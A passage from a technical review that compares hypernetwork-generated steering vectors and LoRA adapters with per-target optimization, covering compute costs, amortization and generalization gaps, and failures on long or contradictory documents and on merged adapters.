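per target. With 200 concepts, HyperTransport costs 64 GPU-hours and LinEAS 55, so the hypernetwork costs under 3 extra GPU-minutes per concept. Many services would gladly pay that. With 1,000 documents, Doc-to-LoRA costs at least 47 extra GPU-minutes per document and saves a wait of ten and a half minutes. Whether that is worth it depends on whether anyone is actually waiting.

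Adding GPUs lets a service optimize many targets at once, but it doesn't easily remove the wait for any one target, because its steps have to run one after another. If the targets are known in advance, the service can avoid the wait without a hypernetwork by optimizing them overnight and storing the results. The choice between the two methods then depends on total compute.

Training a network also delays the first intervention. HyperTransport took 8 hours to train, Doc-to-LoRA took about 5 days, and CLIK took 25.5 days on 64 GPUs. Per-instance optimization can produce its first result within minutes, so it is faster for anyone who needs only a few interventions.

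### Replacing the base model

A hypernetwork produces interventions for one base model. Charakorn and colleagues list the need to retrain Doc-to-LoRA for every new model as a limitation, and Maiorca and colleagues trained a separate hypernetwork for each image generator. Each base model therefore has its own crossover, and targets served on an old model don't count toward the crossover for a new one.

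Suppose a service needs 400 styles over a year. If it uses one image generator throughout, HyperTransport takes 64 GPU-hours and LinEAS takes 110. If it switches to a similar generator halfway through and needs 200 new styles on each, HyperTransport must be trained twice and takes 128 GPU-hours, while LinEAS still takes 110.

However, optimized interventions don't generally carry over to a new model either. If the service keeps its first 200 styles, it has to fit them again, bringing the total to 600 LinEAS runs and 165 GPU-hours. Once retrained, the hypernetwork can regenerate the old styles in under a minute, so it again takes less compute. Frequent model changes therefore favour separate optimization when most targets are short-lived, and a hypernetwork when many existing targets have to be reproduced for each new model.

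Some of the training data can be reused for a new base model. HyperTransport's descriptions of concepts work for any image generator, and HyperSteer can reuse the responses from GPT-4o-mini. Doc-to-LoRA can keep its passages and questions, but the new base model has to answer the questions again because it is the teacher.

Moving to a larger base model need not change the crossover much. Both routes run the base model many times, so T and c_opt grow together and their ratio stays roughly the same. But training requires all of its compute up front, on hardware that can handle the larger model. Maiorca and colleagues consider backpropagation through a very large generator, such as the 20-billion-parameter Qwen-Image-Edit, too computationally demanding to be practical. Prompts need no retraining, although a new model may respond to them differently.

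## How much quality the trained network loses or gains

Comparing the resources the two methods use only makes sense if their interventions are about equally good. HyperTransport comes close to LinEAS, while Doc-to-LoRA does better than context distillation on some datasets and worse on at least one. Splitting the hypernetwork's shortfall by cause makes these results easier to explain.

### Splitting up the shortfall

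Let L₀(c) be the lowest loss that any change to the model could achieve for target c, and θ\*(c) the best intervention in the family. Let H₊ be a hypernetwork whose training included c, and H₋ one trained in the same way without it. The total shortfall on an unseen target, L(H₋(c); c) − L₀(c), is the sum of three differences:

- limit of the intervention family: L(θ\*(c); c) − L₀(c)
- amortization gap: L(H₊(c); c) − L(θ\*(c); c)
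- generalization gap: L(H₋(c); c) − L(H₊(c); c)

In the straight-line example, the best answer for target 3 is 9. If the family only allows values up to 8.5, its best member has a loss of 0.25, which is the family's limit. The line trained with target 3 outputs 8 and has a loss of 1, so the amortization gap is 0.75. The line trained without target 3 outputs 5.67 and has a loss of 11.1, so the generalization gap is 10.1.

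For a real model, nobody knows θ\*(c). Researchers can only compare the hypernetwork with θ̂(c), the intervention that an optimizer actually found from limited data. If both use the same family, its limit cancels out:

L(H(c); c) − L(θ̂(c); c) = amortization gap + generalization gap − optimizer's shortfall

where the optimizer's shortfall is L(θ̂(c); c) − L(θ\*(c); c). The measured difference can therefore be negative, even though the amortization gap can't be.

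### The first measurements

Cremer and colleagues measured the first two parts in variational autoencoders. Let log p(x) be the log-probability that the model assigns to an image x, and L[q] the lower bound on it that training maximizes, where q is the estimated distribution of the hidden quantities. With q\* as the best distribution in the family,

log p(x) − L[q] = (log p(x) − L[q\*]) + (L[q\*] − L[q])

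The first bracket is the limit of the family and the second is the amortization gap. To find q\*, Cremer and colleagues ran a separate optimization for each image. They used only training images, so there was no generalization gap. These are the results in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, for a simple family of Gaussian distributions:

| Images | Limit of the family | Amortization gap | Amortization gap, larger encoder |
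| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (digits) | 1.43 | 1.34 | 1.11 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 3.06 | 4.22 | 3.09 |
| CIFAR-10, simplified (photos) | 14.75 | 37.47 | – |

Amortization accounted for a larger share of the loss on harder images. On CIFAR-10, a more flexible family reduced the loss from the family's own limits to 1.60, but the amortization gap rose to 42.12, so the total fell only from 52.2 to 43.7. Enlarging the family helps little if the network can't find the better solutions in it. The numbers themselves don't carry over to interventions, partly because a variational autoencoder trains its model and encoder together, which lets the model adapt to the encoder's weaknesses in a way a frozen model can't.

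The third part can also be large. In *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*, Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022) trained a variational autoencoder on MNIST for 1,000 passes over the data, and its results on test images got steadily worse. When they retrained only the encoder on the test images, keeping the rest of the model fixed, test results stayed almost constant over the whole training run. Most of the overfitting was therefore in the encoder, the part that does the amortizing.

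### Losses that come from the architecture

A larger encoder narrowed the gap in Cremer and colleagues' experiments, but in some architectures, such as the sparse autoencoder, no amount of training removes it. Sparse coding writes an activation x of M numbers as a combination of at most K directions from a dictionary of N, where N is larger than M, and runs an optimization for every activation to find the strengths of the directions. The autoencoder's encoder amortizes this by computing the strengths in one step, as max(0, Wx + b).

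O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that such an encoder always has an amortization gap if two or more directions can be active at once, even when theory guarantees that an optimizer can recover the correct strengths. They proved this by counting dimensions. The encoder computes all N entries of Wx from the M numbers in x, so the entries can vary in at most M independent ways. The correct strengths vary in more ways than that, and applying the same simple function to each entry doesn't make up the difference.

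For example, take three directions in a plane, 120° apart, with strengths that are never negative. Direction 1 is active whenever x lies less than 120° to either side of it, which is a sector of 240°. The encoder's output for direction 1 is positive only on one side of a straight line, and that region is too narrow. If the encoder's weights point along direction 1 and the bias is zero, its output when directions 1 and 2 have strengths s₁ and s₂ is

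max(0, s₁ − s₂/2)

With s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 3, this is max(0, −0.5) = 0, so the encoder misses direction 1. Changing the weights and biases moves the line but keeps it straight.

On synthetic data with 16 directions in 8 dimensions, O'Neill and colleagues found that an encoder with one wide hidden layer had a correlation with the true strengths about 0.1 higher than the sparse autoencoder's. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding did best, by more than 10%. Sparse coding's advantage was less clear on activations from the language model GPT-2, where it had a larger reconstruction error than the sparse autoencoder (0.070 against 0.061) but used about half as many directions. O'Neill and colleagues say they had not tuned sparse coding for experiments of that size. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) still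 describes the quality lost by using a sparse autoencoder's encoder as its amortization gap.

Hypernetworks that generate interventions have several layers, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. But the same counting argument applies to a linear output head, which can only combine a fixed set of patterns. If the best adapters vary in more ways than those patterns can capture, a gap remains however long the network trains.

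A network can also lose information when it condenses its input. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (Young, 2026) analyses this loss for Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts a curve from n measured points and gives an error bar for each prediction. The exact calculation takes about n³ operations. A neural process is a network that amortizes this calculation by encoding each point, averaging the encodings and predicting from the average.

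In Young's smallest example, the encoding of a point at location x is √2 cos(πx). Points at 0.10 and 0.90 have the encodings 1.345 and −1.345, and points at 0.45 and 0.55 have 0.221 and −0.221. Both pairs average to zero, so the network must give both pairs the same uncertainty. The correct variances are 0.30 and 0.94, because the widely spaced points reveal more about the curve. Averaging the squared encodings too would distinguish the pairs, since those averages are 1.81 and 0.05. When each point has several encodings, the equivalent is second-order pooling, which averages the products of all pairs of each point's encodings across the points.

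With three encodings per point, Young measured these amortization gaps:

| Points | Averaging | Second-order pooling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.0082 | 0.0016 |
| 100 | 0.0052 | 0.00053 |
| 500 | 0.0014 | 0.000028 |

The gap shrinks roughly as n^−0.81 with averaging and as n^−1.75 with second-order pooling. Another error, in the error bars, persists. In the exact method, the error bars depend on where the points are but not on the values measured there. A neural process computes them from encodings that mix the two, so they change when the values change. Young measured this unwanted variation in a trained network. The part due to measurement noise fell from 0.015 with 5 points to 0.0008 with 1,000, but the part due to the curve itself stayed at about 0.21. Pooling the same encodings differently wouldn't remove it. Young's solution is to compute the error bars from the locations alone.

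HyperTransport also averages its sentence embeddings, which discards information about how much the sentences differ from each other, even though the spread of the activations affects the best scale w. The loss is probably small, because the version that processed the sentences individually did no better. Generative Adapter already uses a form of second-order pooling, since it sums h hᵀ over a text's tokens. Young's rates apply only to Gaussian processes, so they don't predict how much either system gains or loses.

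### HyperTransport and LinEAS on the same concepts

HyperTransport provides the cleanest measurement on real interventions. Maiorca and colleagues took 32 concepts from the training set of the FLUX.2 [klein] hypernetwork and fitted LinEAS to each one separately. Both methods use the same intervention family and change the same layers. Using training concepts excludes the generalization gap from the comparison. On held-out concepts, the difference between the methods would include that gap, because LinEAS would have trained on the concept and the hypernetwork would not. They also compared the methods concept by concept, so differences in difficulty between concepts add little noise.

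| Method | Concept fidelity | Input fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 0.200 | 0.459 |
| LinEAS | 0.292 | 0.414 |
| HyperTransport | 0.303 | 0.370 |
| Difference, with 95% interval | +0.011 ± 0.010 | −0.044 ± 0.012 |

HyperTransport scored higher than LinEAS on concept fidelity for 21 of the 32 concepts, but it preserved the original prompt clearly less well. It steers harder, so its higher concept score doesn't mean its interventions are better. Maiorca and colleagues use the average of the two scores to argue that full strength is the best setting. By that average, LinEAS leads 0.353 to 0.337. It would be more informative to reduce HyperTransport's strength until both methods preserved the prompt equally well, and then compare their concept scores.

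The two methods also minimized different losses. HyperTransport used absolute differences between the sorted activations, and LinEAS used squared differences. When Maiorca and colleagues trained HyperTransport on squared differences for DMD2, its concept fidelity on held-out concepts fell from 0.280 to 0.271 and its input fidelity rose from 0.416 to 0.437. LinEAS scored 0.278 and 0.431 on the same concepts, so with the same loss both methods average about 0.354 across the two scores. If the loss affects FLUX.2 as it does DMD2, the choice of loss explains most of the difference in concept fidelity in the paired test and about half of the difference in input fidelity.

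Results on training and held-out concepts for all three generators give a rough idea of the generalization gap. The table has HyperTransport's score minus LinEAS's:

| Generator | Concepts | Concept fidelity | Input fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DMD2 | training | +0.015 | −0.028 |
| DMD2 | held-out | +0.002 | −0.015 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | training | +0.007 | −0.012 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | held-out | +0.002 | −0.008 |
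| FLUX.2 [klein] | training (32) | +0.011 | −0.044 |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | held-out | −0.002 | −0.021 |

The hypernetwork steers unfamiliar concepts more gently. As a result, on DMD2 its concept fidelity is 0.013 lower than that of LinEAS, but its input fidelity is 0.013 higher. Concept fidelity alone would overstate the generalization gap, while input fidelity alone would wrongly suggest that the hypernetwork does better than LinEAS on these concepts.

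### When the separate fit has too little data

A hypernetwork can produce better interventions than separate optimization when each target has only a few examples. Separate optimization overfits to those few examples, while the hypernetwork has learned from the examples of many targets.

The straight-line example illustrates this with one change. The best solution is still c², but the optimizer has only n measurements of it, each with random noise of variance 1. If it averages them, its expected squared error is 1/n. A single straight line fitted to the measurements for 200 targets spread evenly between 0 and 2 has an average squared error of about 0.089 because it can't match the curve. Noise adds only 2/(200n) to that error, because the line has just two parameters, estimated from all 200n measurements.

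| Measurements per target | Error of the separate fit | Error of the shared line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.099 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.091 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.089 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.089 |

The shared line wins with up to 11 measurements per target. Beyond that, the separate fit keeps improving and the line doesn't.

Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *Amortized Inference Regularization*, found a similar effect in variational autoencoders. They added noise to the encoder's input during training, which forces it to give similar outputs for similar inputs. Under simplifying assumptions, the best encoder of this kind outputs

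η(x) = Σ_i w_i(x) η_i

where η_i is the best solution for training example i, and the weights w_i(x) add up to 1 and are larger for examples near x. It therefore averages the solutions of neighbouring examples. On test images, this reduced the encoder's total shortfall from 8.54 to 6.83 nats on MNIST and from 28.9 to 23.9 on a set of silhouettes, but raised it from 12.0 to 12.4 on a set of handwritten characters. So limiting what a network can fit may improve its results on new data. Averaging neighbours is riskier for LoRA factors, where good solutions can cancel out.

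Maiorca and colleagues tested the effect of scarce data directly by describing each held-out concept with one sentence instead of 32:

| Method on DMD2 | Concept, 32 sentences | Concept, 1 sentence | Input, 32 sentences | Input, 1 sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LinEAS | 0.278 | 0.307 | 0.431 | 0.328 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.322 | 0.296 | 0.355 | 0.358 |
| HyperTransport | 0.280 | 0.247 | 0.416 | 0.435 |

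LinEAS overfits to a single sentence because each sentence in the data combines the concept with a randomly chosen topic, and LinEAS cannot separate the two from one example. Its concept score rises a little, but its output loses much of the prompt's content. HyperTransport steers more cautiously. The average of its two scores is 0.341, compared with 0.318 for LinEAS and 0.336 for no steering. In practice, this shortage of sentences is easy to avoid because a language model can write more.

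For documents, questions are the scarce data. On 100 passages from SQuAD, Charakorn and colleagues measured a relative score of 0.866 for Doc-to-LoRA and 0.506 to 0.650 for distillation with 20 to 100 generated questions. Both methods used rank-8 adapters on the same matrices, so the difference doesn't come from the intervention family. Charakorn and colleagues attribute it to the hypernetwork training on far more questions.

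The size of this lead is uncertain. In another of their experiments on SQuAD, distillation with 20 questions scored 0.689 and Doc-to-LoRA 0.814, so the lead was 0.125 instead of 0.360. Doc-to-LoRA had also trained on questions from SQuAD and two other test datasets, DROP and ROPES, which could have taught it the expected style of answer. Charakorn and colleagues checked this by training a version without any of these datasets:

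| Method | SQuAD | DROP | ROPES |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 0.814 | 0.655 | 0.906 |
| Doc-to-LoRA without question-answering datasets | 0.838 | 0.574 | 0.923 |
| Distillation, 20 questions | 0.689 | 0.504 | 0.776 |

Without them, the hypernetwork still beat distillation on all three, although its lead on DROP shrank by more than half. Familiarity with the tests is therefore not the main reason for its advantage.

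### Where separate optimization does better

On long documents, the results are mixed. MultiFieldQA has questions about articles from many fields, and QASPER has questions about research papers. Scores are relative to the model with the shortened document in its prompt:

| Method | MultiFieldQA | QASPER |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doc-to-LoRA, all layers at once | 0.481 | 0.534 |
| Doc-to-LoRA, one layer at a time | 0.485 | 0.543 |
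| Distillation, 5 generated questions | 0.419 | 0.446 |
| Distillation, 25 generated questions | 0.528 | 0.480 |
| Distillation on the test question itself | 1.041 | 0.945 |

On MultiFieldQA, distillation overtook the hypernetwork with 25 questions, even though distillation had to work from shortened documents. It took 431 seconds per document, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 for Doc-to-LoRA. On QASPER, the hypernetwork stayed ahead, and going from 5 to 25 questions improved distillation by only 0.034. The number of questions a separate fit needs evidently depends on the documents, so the SQuAD result doesn't establish a general advantage for the hypernetwork.

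Distillation on the test question did much better than either method. It isn't usable in practice, but it gives a rough upper limit on how much quality the hypernetwork loses, because a single adapter for all questions can't do better on average than the best adapter for each question. If the optimizer came close to those best adapters, the amortization and generalization gaps add up to at most 0.988 − 0.866 ≈ 0.12 on the SQuAD passages. On MultiFieldQA the same calculation gives 0.56, which is too loose to be useful. Much of that could be the limit of the family, since one small adapter has to store the answers to anything someone might ask about a long document.

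Charakorn and colleagues also doubled the adapter's rank to 16. Doc-to-LoRA's score rose from 0.814 to 0.896 on SQuAD and from 0.655 to 0.711 on DROP, but fell from 0.906 to 0.895 on ROPES. The limited capacity of rank-8 adapters may therefore have been part of the problem. But the larger version also took more compute to train, which could have reduced the amortization gap.

Training a network on many targets can also introduce a flaw that its outputs share. In one test, Charakorn and colleagues replaced each SQuAD passage with an unrelated text, either the sentence "You are a useful assistant" or a book chapter, and then asked the original questions, so the model had to answer from its own knowledge. With the unrelated text in its prompt, the model scored 0.201 for the sentence and 0.175 for the chapter. It scored 0.211 and 0.203 after distillation with 10 questions, but only 0.096 and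 0.126 with Doc-to-LoRA's adapters. This is probably because every training question was about the stored document, so the hypernetwork learned to produce adapters that make the model treat every question as being about that document. Adding unrelated questions to the training data might fix this. Tests with questions only about the stored document can't detect the loss.

### Comparing different intervention families

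HyperSteer's lead over ReFT-r1 comes partly from its larger intervention family, since its best version computes a new vector for every prompt. The fixed-vector version, which scored 0.512 on Gemma-2-2B, makes it possible to split the lead into two parts:

0.742 − 0.509 = (0.742 − 0.512) + (0.512 − 0.509) = 0.230 + 0.003

Only the 0.003 figure comes from comparing a hypernetwork with an optimizer in nearly the same family. On Gemma-2-9B, the same split gives 0.340 and 0.121, and the hypernetwork seems to have found clearly better fixed vectors than the optimizer.

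Better-tuned separate optimization reverses this result. Wu, Yu and colleagues trained vectors separately with random strengths and the same kind of loss, and these beat HyperSteer's fixed vectors by 0.568 to 0.512 on the 2B model and by 0.788 to 0.751 on the 9B model. The fixed-vector version's amortization gap is therefore at least about 0.06 on the 2B model and 0.04 on the 9B model. The comparison with ReFT-r1 hid this gap because ReFT-r1 was a weak optimizer.

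The input-dependent version should be compared with a per-concept method that also adapts to the input. Sun and colleagues list results for one such method, LoReFT, which trains a separate low-rank change for each concept and computes it from the current activation. LoReFT scored 0.722 on the 2B model, which reduces HyperSteer's lead there from 0.233 to 0.020. On the 9B model, LoReFT scored 0.777 and HyperSteer 1.091. This larger lead may be real, but LoReFT's score comes from AxBench, where the settings for some other per-concept methods turned out to be far from the best.

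## Targets the network has never seen

A hypernetwork that does well on the held-out targets in one test may still fail on the next target a user requests, because a target can be new in several ways. It can be a new example of a familiar kind, such as another painter's style for a network trained on hundreds of styles. It can be larger than anything in training, such as a 16,000-token report for a network trained only on texts of up to 4,000 tokens. It can be a different kind of target, such as a picture instead of a description, or a document that contradicts what the model learned in pretraining. People may also use the intervention in a new way, for example by asking a question unrelated to the stored document.

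Most of the held-out scores so far measured performance on new targets similar to those in training, and hypernetworks handle those fairly well. The serious failures occur with larger targets and with uses that training didn't cover.

### More training targets

Sun and colleagues trained HyperSteer on sets of 10 to 16,000 concepts and tested each version on concepts outside its training set. The score on these new concepts rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training concepts, so going from 100 to 1,000 helped about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

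Jin and colleagues ran a similar experiment with FLAS, using 9; 500; 1,900; 5,500; and 16,000 concepts. The held-out score on Gemma-2-2B rose with each increase and passed prompting's score of 0.762 somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts.

The extra training concepts mainly made the steering stronger, while relevance and fluency stayed about the same. Raising the steering strength T at test time made the concept much more noticeable for the versions trained on only 500 or 1,900 concepts. A network trained on too few concepts seems to steer in a useful direction for an unfamiliar concept, but not far enough. HyperTransport's milder steering of held-out concepts fits this pattern.

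Even with 16,000 training concepts, HyperSteer scores 0.134 lower on held-out concepts than on held-in ones on the 2B model. The real gap is probably a little larger, because prompting scores 0.031 higher on the held-out concepts, which suggests that they are slightly easier. FLAS has a gap of only 0.010 on the 2B model and 0.072 on the 9B model. Its gap on the 2B model is clearly smaller than HyperSteer's, even allowing for chance in the choice of test concepts.

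### How the network receives the target

More training concepts help only if the hypernetwork can tell how a new concept relates to them. In HyperTransport, this depends on the encoder that turns sentences into numbers. Maiorca and colleagues trained the same hypernetwork with nine different encoders for the image generator DMD2. These are the results for five of them:

| Encoder | Concept fidelity, training | Concept fidelity, held-out | Input fidelity, held-out |
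| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP ViT-bigG | 0.288 | 0.270 | 0.436 |
| CLIP ViT-B | 0.287 | 0.268 | 0.438 |
| BGE Large | 0.283 | 0.258 | 0.442 |
| MiniLM | 0.282 | 0.251 | 0.444 |
| ModernBERT Large | 0.243 | 0.230 | 0.454 |

The two CLIP encoders learned from images and their captions, the other three from text alone. On training concepts MiniLM is nearly as good as CLIP, so its embeddings contain enough information to tell the concepts apart. On held-out concepts it falls by 0.031, compared with 0.018 for CLIP. Without steering, concept fidelity is 0.204, so MiniLM's effect on new concepts is more than a quarter smaller than CLIP's. A likely reason is that CLIP places descriptions close together when the images they describe look alike, even if the wording differs. (The comparison may favour CLIP a little, because a CLIP model also computes the scores.)

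ModernBERT has the smallest drop, 0.013, but only because it also did badly on the training concepts, so a small drop is not in itself a sign of quality.

Maiorca and colleagues also checked whether HyperTransport succeeds only on near-duplicates of training concepts. Their list includes both "dry-brush" and "dry-brush-technique", for example. They measured how far each of the 158 held-out concepts lies from its nearest training concept in CLIP's space and divided the concepts into three groups. The table gives concept fidelity:

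| Distance to nearest training concept | DMD2 | Nitro-1-PixArt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near | 0.282 | 0.276 |
| Medium | 0.274 | 0.263 |
| Far | 0.284 | 0.257 |

On DMD2, distance made no difference to scores (rank correlation −0.02). On Nitro-1-PixArt, scores declined with distance (−0.21). This decline is probably real, since the near and far groups differ by 0.019 and, with about 53 concepts per group, the standard error of that difference is about 0.007. Maiorca and colleagues discount the decline because it is smaller than the spread between individual concepts, but a group average is much more precise than a single score. The hypernetwork may not be the cause, since distant concepts could be harder for every method. LinEAS's scores for the same three groups would show whether they are.

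HyperTransport also works from reference pictures after training on text alone, though the effect is weaker. When Maiorca and colleagues instead trained the network on pictures and then gave it text, the style overwhelmed the content of the image. Concept fidelity rose to 0.348, but input fidelity fell to 0.205, from 0.467 without steering. CLIP's embeddings of pictures and of text are evidently not interchangeable, even though they share a space.

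More surprisingly, Charakorn and colleagues found that Doc-to-LoRA's hypernetwork, trained only on text, could turn photos into adapters for Gemma-2-2B, which can't process images. They used Gemma-3-4B, which accepts both images and text, to read the input. When asked to classify a photo using ten listed options, such as "church" and "golf ball", the adapted model was right 75% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

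The model that reads the photo accounts for much of this result, because it has already learned to process images and words together. Picking one of ten classes also takes far less information than answering questions about a document. Switching to this model lowered the relative score on SQuAD from 0.814 to 0.705.

### Longer documents

Charakorn and colleagues first tested Doc-to-LoRA on texts longer than those it was trained on. They hid a sentence such as "The special magic number is 0042" in filler text and trained a separate version of Doc-to-LoRA on 640,000 of these texts, each 32 to 256 tokens long. The adapted model had to give the number without the text in its prompt. At test time, the method split longer texts into chunks of up to 1,024 tokens and combined the chunks' adapters. Retrieval stayed almost perfect up to about 40,000 tokens, over 150 times the length of the longest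 training text, and then declined gradually. Gemma-2-2B with the text in its prompt failed beyond its limit of 8,000 tokens.

Real documents are much harder than this test, in which the question is always the same, so the hypernetwork can learn in advance which sentence to keep. There are only 10,000 possible answers, or about 13 bits of information. Everything else is filler, and a chunk of filler can produce an adapter that does almost nothing, so the 39 irrelevant chunks need not interfere with the one that contains the number. In a real report, every chunk contains something a reader might ask about, so all the adapters have to work at once.

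Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizer*, tested this harder case with DeepSeek v4 Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters. Their hypernetwork learned to produce adapters from which the model can reproduce a whole document. The training documents had up to 4,096 tokens, in at most eight chunks. In the test, the model predicts each token of an unseen document from the adapter and the preceding tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for the same 32 documents, cut to different lengths:

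| Tokens | Chunks | With adapter | Without adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | 1 | 93.1 | 67.8 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 87.3 | 65.7 |
| 4,096 | 8 | 82.0 | 64.6 |
| 8,192 | 16 | 69.0 | 66.2 |
| 16,384 | 32 | 25.4 | 67.6 |

The adapter adds 17 to 25 points within the trained range but less than 3 at twice the trained length. At four times the trained length, it ruins predictions that the model makes well on its own.

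A change of genre reduced performance much less. All the training documents came from PDF files. On public-domain books, the model with adapters averaged 81.0% for lengths up to 4,096 tokens, compared with about 87% on PDFs.

Two features of the design may explain why the failure is so abrupt. The method adds up the chunks' weight updates without scaling down the total, so 32 chunks can change the model far more than eight did in training. Each chunk is also labeled with its position in the document, and the hypernetwork wasn't trained on positions beyond the eighth. Devine and colleagues conclude that a longer range requires training on longer documents.

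Doc-to-LoRA's earlier results fall between these extremes. On real documents of up to 32,000 tokens, it kept between about half and 86% of the prompted model's score.

### Documents that contradict the model

A document may also contradict what the model learned in training, for example by stating that the UK has moved its capital to Birmingham. In *The Override Gap*, Cheng, Shi and Li (2026) tested this with Doc-to-LoRA's published hypernetworks. With the generated adapters, Gemma-2B correctly answered 96.7% of 245 questions about invented companies, people and treaties. But on 194 questions where the document contradicted a real fact, it gave the document's answer only 53.1% of the time, and only 46.4% of the time for the best-known facts, such as the capitals of major countries.

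Cheng and colleagues describe this as a contest between two answers. A language model gives every possible answer y a score ℓ(y), called a logit, and picks the highest. Before the adapter is in place, the old answer leads by

Δ_prior = ℓ(old answer) − ℓ(document's answer)

The adapter changes both scores and shifts the balance by

Δ_adapter = change in ℓ(document's answer) − change in ℓ(old answer)

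The document's answer wins only if Δ_adapter > Δ_prior.

Suppose the model scores London at 12 and Birmingham at 4, and the adapter raises Birmingham by 4 and lowers London by 1. The adapter's margin of 5 is smaller than London's lead of 8, so the model still outputs London. The same margin would change the answer for a less familiar fact, where the old answer leads by 3.

Cheng and colleagues argue that the adapter's margin is about the same for every document. Training documents rarely contradict the model, so the hypernetwork never learns to produce a larger margin against well-known facts. But the old answer's lead grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of times the fact appeared in pretraining.

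To test this, they grouped the questions by the probability that the unmodified model gives to the old answer. On Gemma-2B, the adapters' success rate fell from 68% for the weakest beliefs to 16% for the strongest. The pattern was less regular on Mistral-7B, where the rate was 55%, 59% and 58% in the first three groups and 19% in the last, which contains only 16 questions.

If an adapter points in the right direction but is too weak, enlarging it should help. Cheng and colleagues multiplied the A matrices by 1.75 in the quarter of the layers where the adapter was largest. A second version first asks the unmodified model the question. If the model is unsure, the adapter stays as it is. If the model answers confidently, the method doubles A in the top third of the layers. Neither version needs any training. These are the success rates on Gemma-2B in percent:

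| Adapter | Invented facts | Contradictions, best-known facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As generated | 96.7 | 46.4 |
| Enlarged for every question | 95.5 | 60.9 |
| Enlarged only against confident answers | 97.1 | 71.0 |

A third model, Qwen-4B, also supports the explanation. Its adapters were about a quarter as large as Gemma's and overturned only 35.6% of the facts. Multiplying A by 3 raised this to 74.7%.

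However, enlarging by a factor of 3 in all of Gemma's layers lowered the F1 score on ordinary SQuAD questions from 70.0 to 47.5. Enlarging in only the top quarter of the layers lowered it to 64.2.

Adding contradictory documents to the training data might not solve the problem. Doc-to-LoRA learns from the base model's answers with the document in the prompt, and the base model often still gives the old fact. On moderately well-known facts, the best enlarged adapters beat putting the document in the prompt by 18 points. The training answers would have to come from the document itself. ROME and similar fact editors largely avoid this problem because they optimize each change until the new answer becomes likely.

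### Questions about something else

Doc-to-LoRA's adapters can also interfere with answers to questions unrelated to the document. In the earlier test with one irrelevant sentence, the score on SQuAD questions asked without their passages fell from 0.201 to 0.096.

Cheng and colleagues found less interference on other tests. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, Gemma-2B scored 31.5% without an adapter and 28.0% with one for an unrelated document. Mistral-7B scored 65.5% without and 66.7% with. Each test had 200 questions, so differences this small could be noise. But Gemma's score fell to 20.2% with enlarged adapters, because the method enlarges an adapter when the model answers confidently, even if the document is irrelevant.

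To fix this, they check whether the question and the document share a word of at least four letters, ignoring very common words. If they don't, the adapter stays off. This brought Gemma's score back to 31.2%. The check can miss paraphrases, because a question about "the WHO" may not share such a word with a document about the World Health Organization. In a test with 20 rephrased questions, it wrongly switched the adapter off for three. Adding a short list of acronyms and lowering the minimum to three letters fixed all three.

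When Charakorn and colleagues tried to store the question, rather than the passage, in the adapter, recall was 0.587, well above the 0.185 of a model given the question but no passage. However, only 4.4% of the words in the responses belonged to the correct answers. A model that summarized the passage without knowing the question would also include many of the right words, so the high recall is weak evidence that the adapter stored the question. A fairer baseline would be the unmodified model given the passage but no question.

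### Several documents in one adapter

Cheng and colleagues also joined three contradictory documents into one text. The generated adapters overturned only 3 of 18 facts, and the enlarged adapters overturned 8.

In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied how to combine adapters for separate documents into one. They first compared adapters for 500 SQuAD passages and found that generated adapters were much more similar to each other than adapters fine-tuned separately on each passage. The average cosine similarity of the weight updates between passages was 0.144 for Doc-to-LoRA and 0.888 for *SHINE*, which both generate adapters, and between 0.001 and 0.025 for the fine-tuned adapters.

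If each adapter consists of a part shared by all documents and a part specific to its own document, and all these parts are perpendicular to one another, then a similarity of 0.888 means that the shared part makes up about 89% of the adapter's squared size. The remaining 11% can still store a lot, because *SHINE*'s adapters are so large that the document-specific part is about eight times the size of a whole fine-tuned adapter.

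The shared part causes trouble when someone adds adapters together, because the sum contains it once per document. If N adapters have equal size and average similarity c, their sum is

√(N + N(N − 1)c)

times as large as one of them. For five fine-tuned adapters, this is about 2.2. For five *SHINE* adapters it is 4.8, and the sum scored 0.0 on questions about the five passages. Ten Doc-to-LoRA adapters also give 4.8, and their sum scored 0.6.

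The size of the summed adapters is only part of the problem. When Yang and colleagues scaled the sum of five Doc-to-LoRA adapters back to the size of one, it still scored only 21.8, compared with 66.8 when each passage kept its own adapter. Scaling the sum down also weakens each document's part of it.

Their solution is to merge earlier, inside the hypernetwork. Just before its final layers, the hypernetwork represents each document by a set of intermediate vectors, or latents. Latent Merger averages these across documents and adds a correction from a small transformer. The hypernetwork's frozen final layers then turn the result into a single adapter of the usual rank. The small transformer trained on groups of two to five passages, with the answers from each passage's own adapter as its targets. These are the F1 scores on SQuAD:

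| Method | Doc-to-LoRA, 2 | Doc-to-LoRA, 5 | Doc-to-LoRA, 10 | SHINE, 2 | SHINE, 5 | SHINE, 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of adapters | 30.9 | 22.9 | 0.6 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average weight update, compressed | 48.5 | 22.0 | 15.5 | 44.6 | 29.3 | 23.6 |
| Average of latents | 47.6 | 25.2 | 18.6 | 45.4 | 30.6 | 23.5 |
| Latent Merger | 50.7 | 29.8 | 21.0 | 50.2 | 39.8 | 30.2 |

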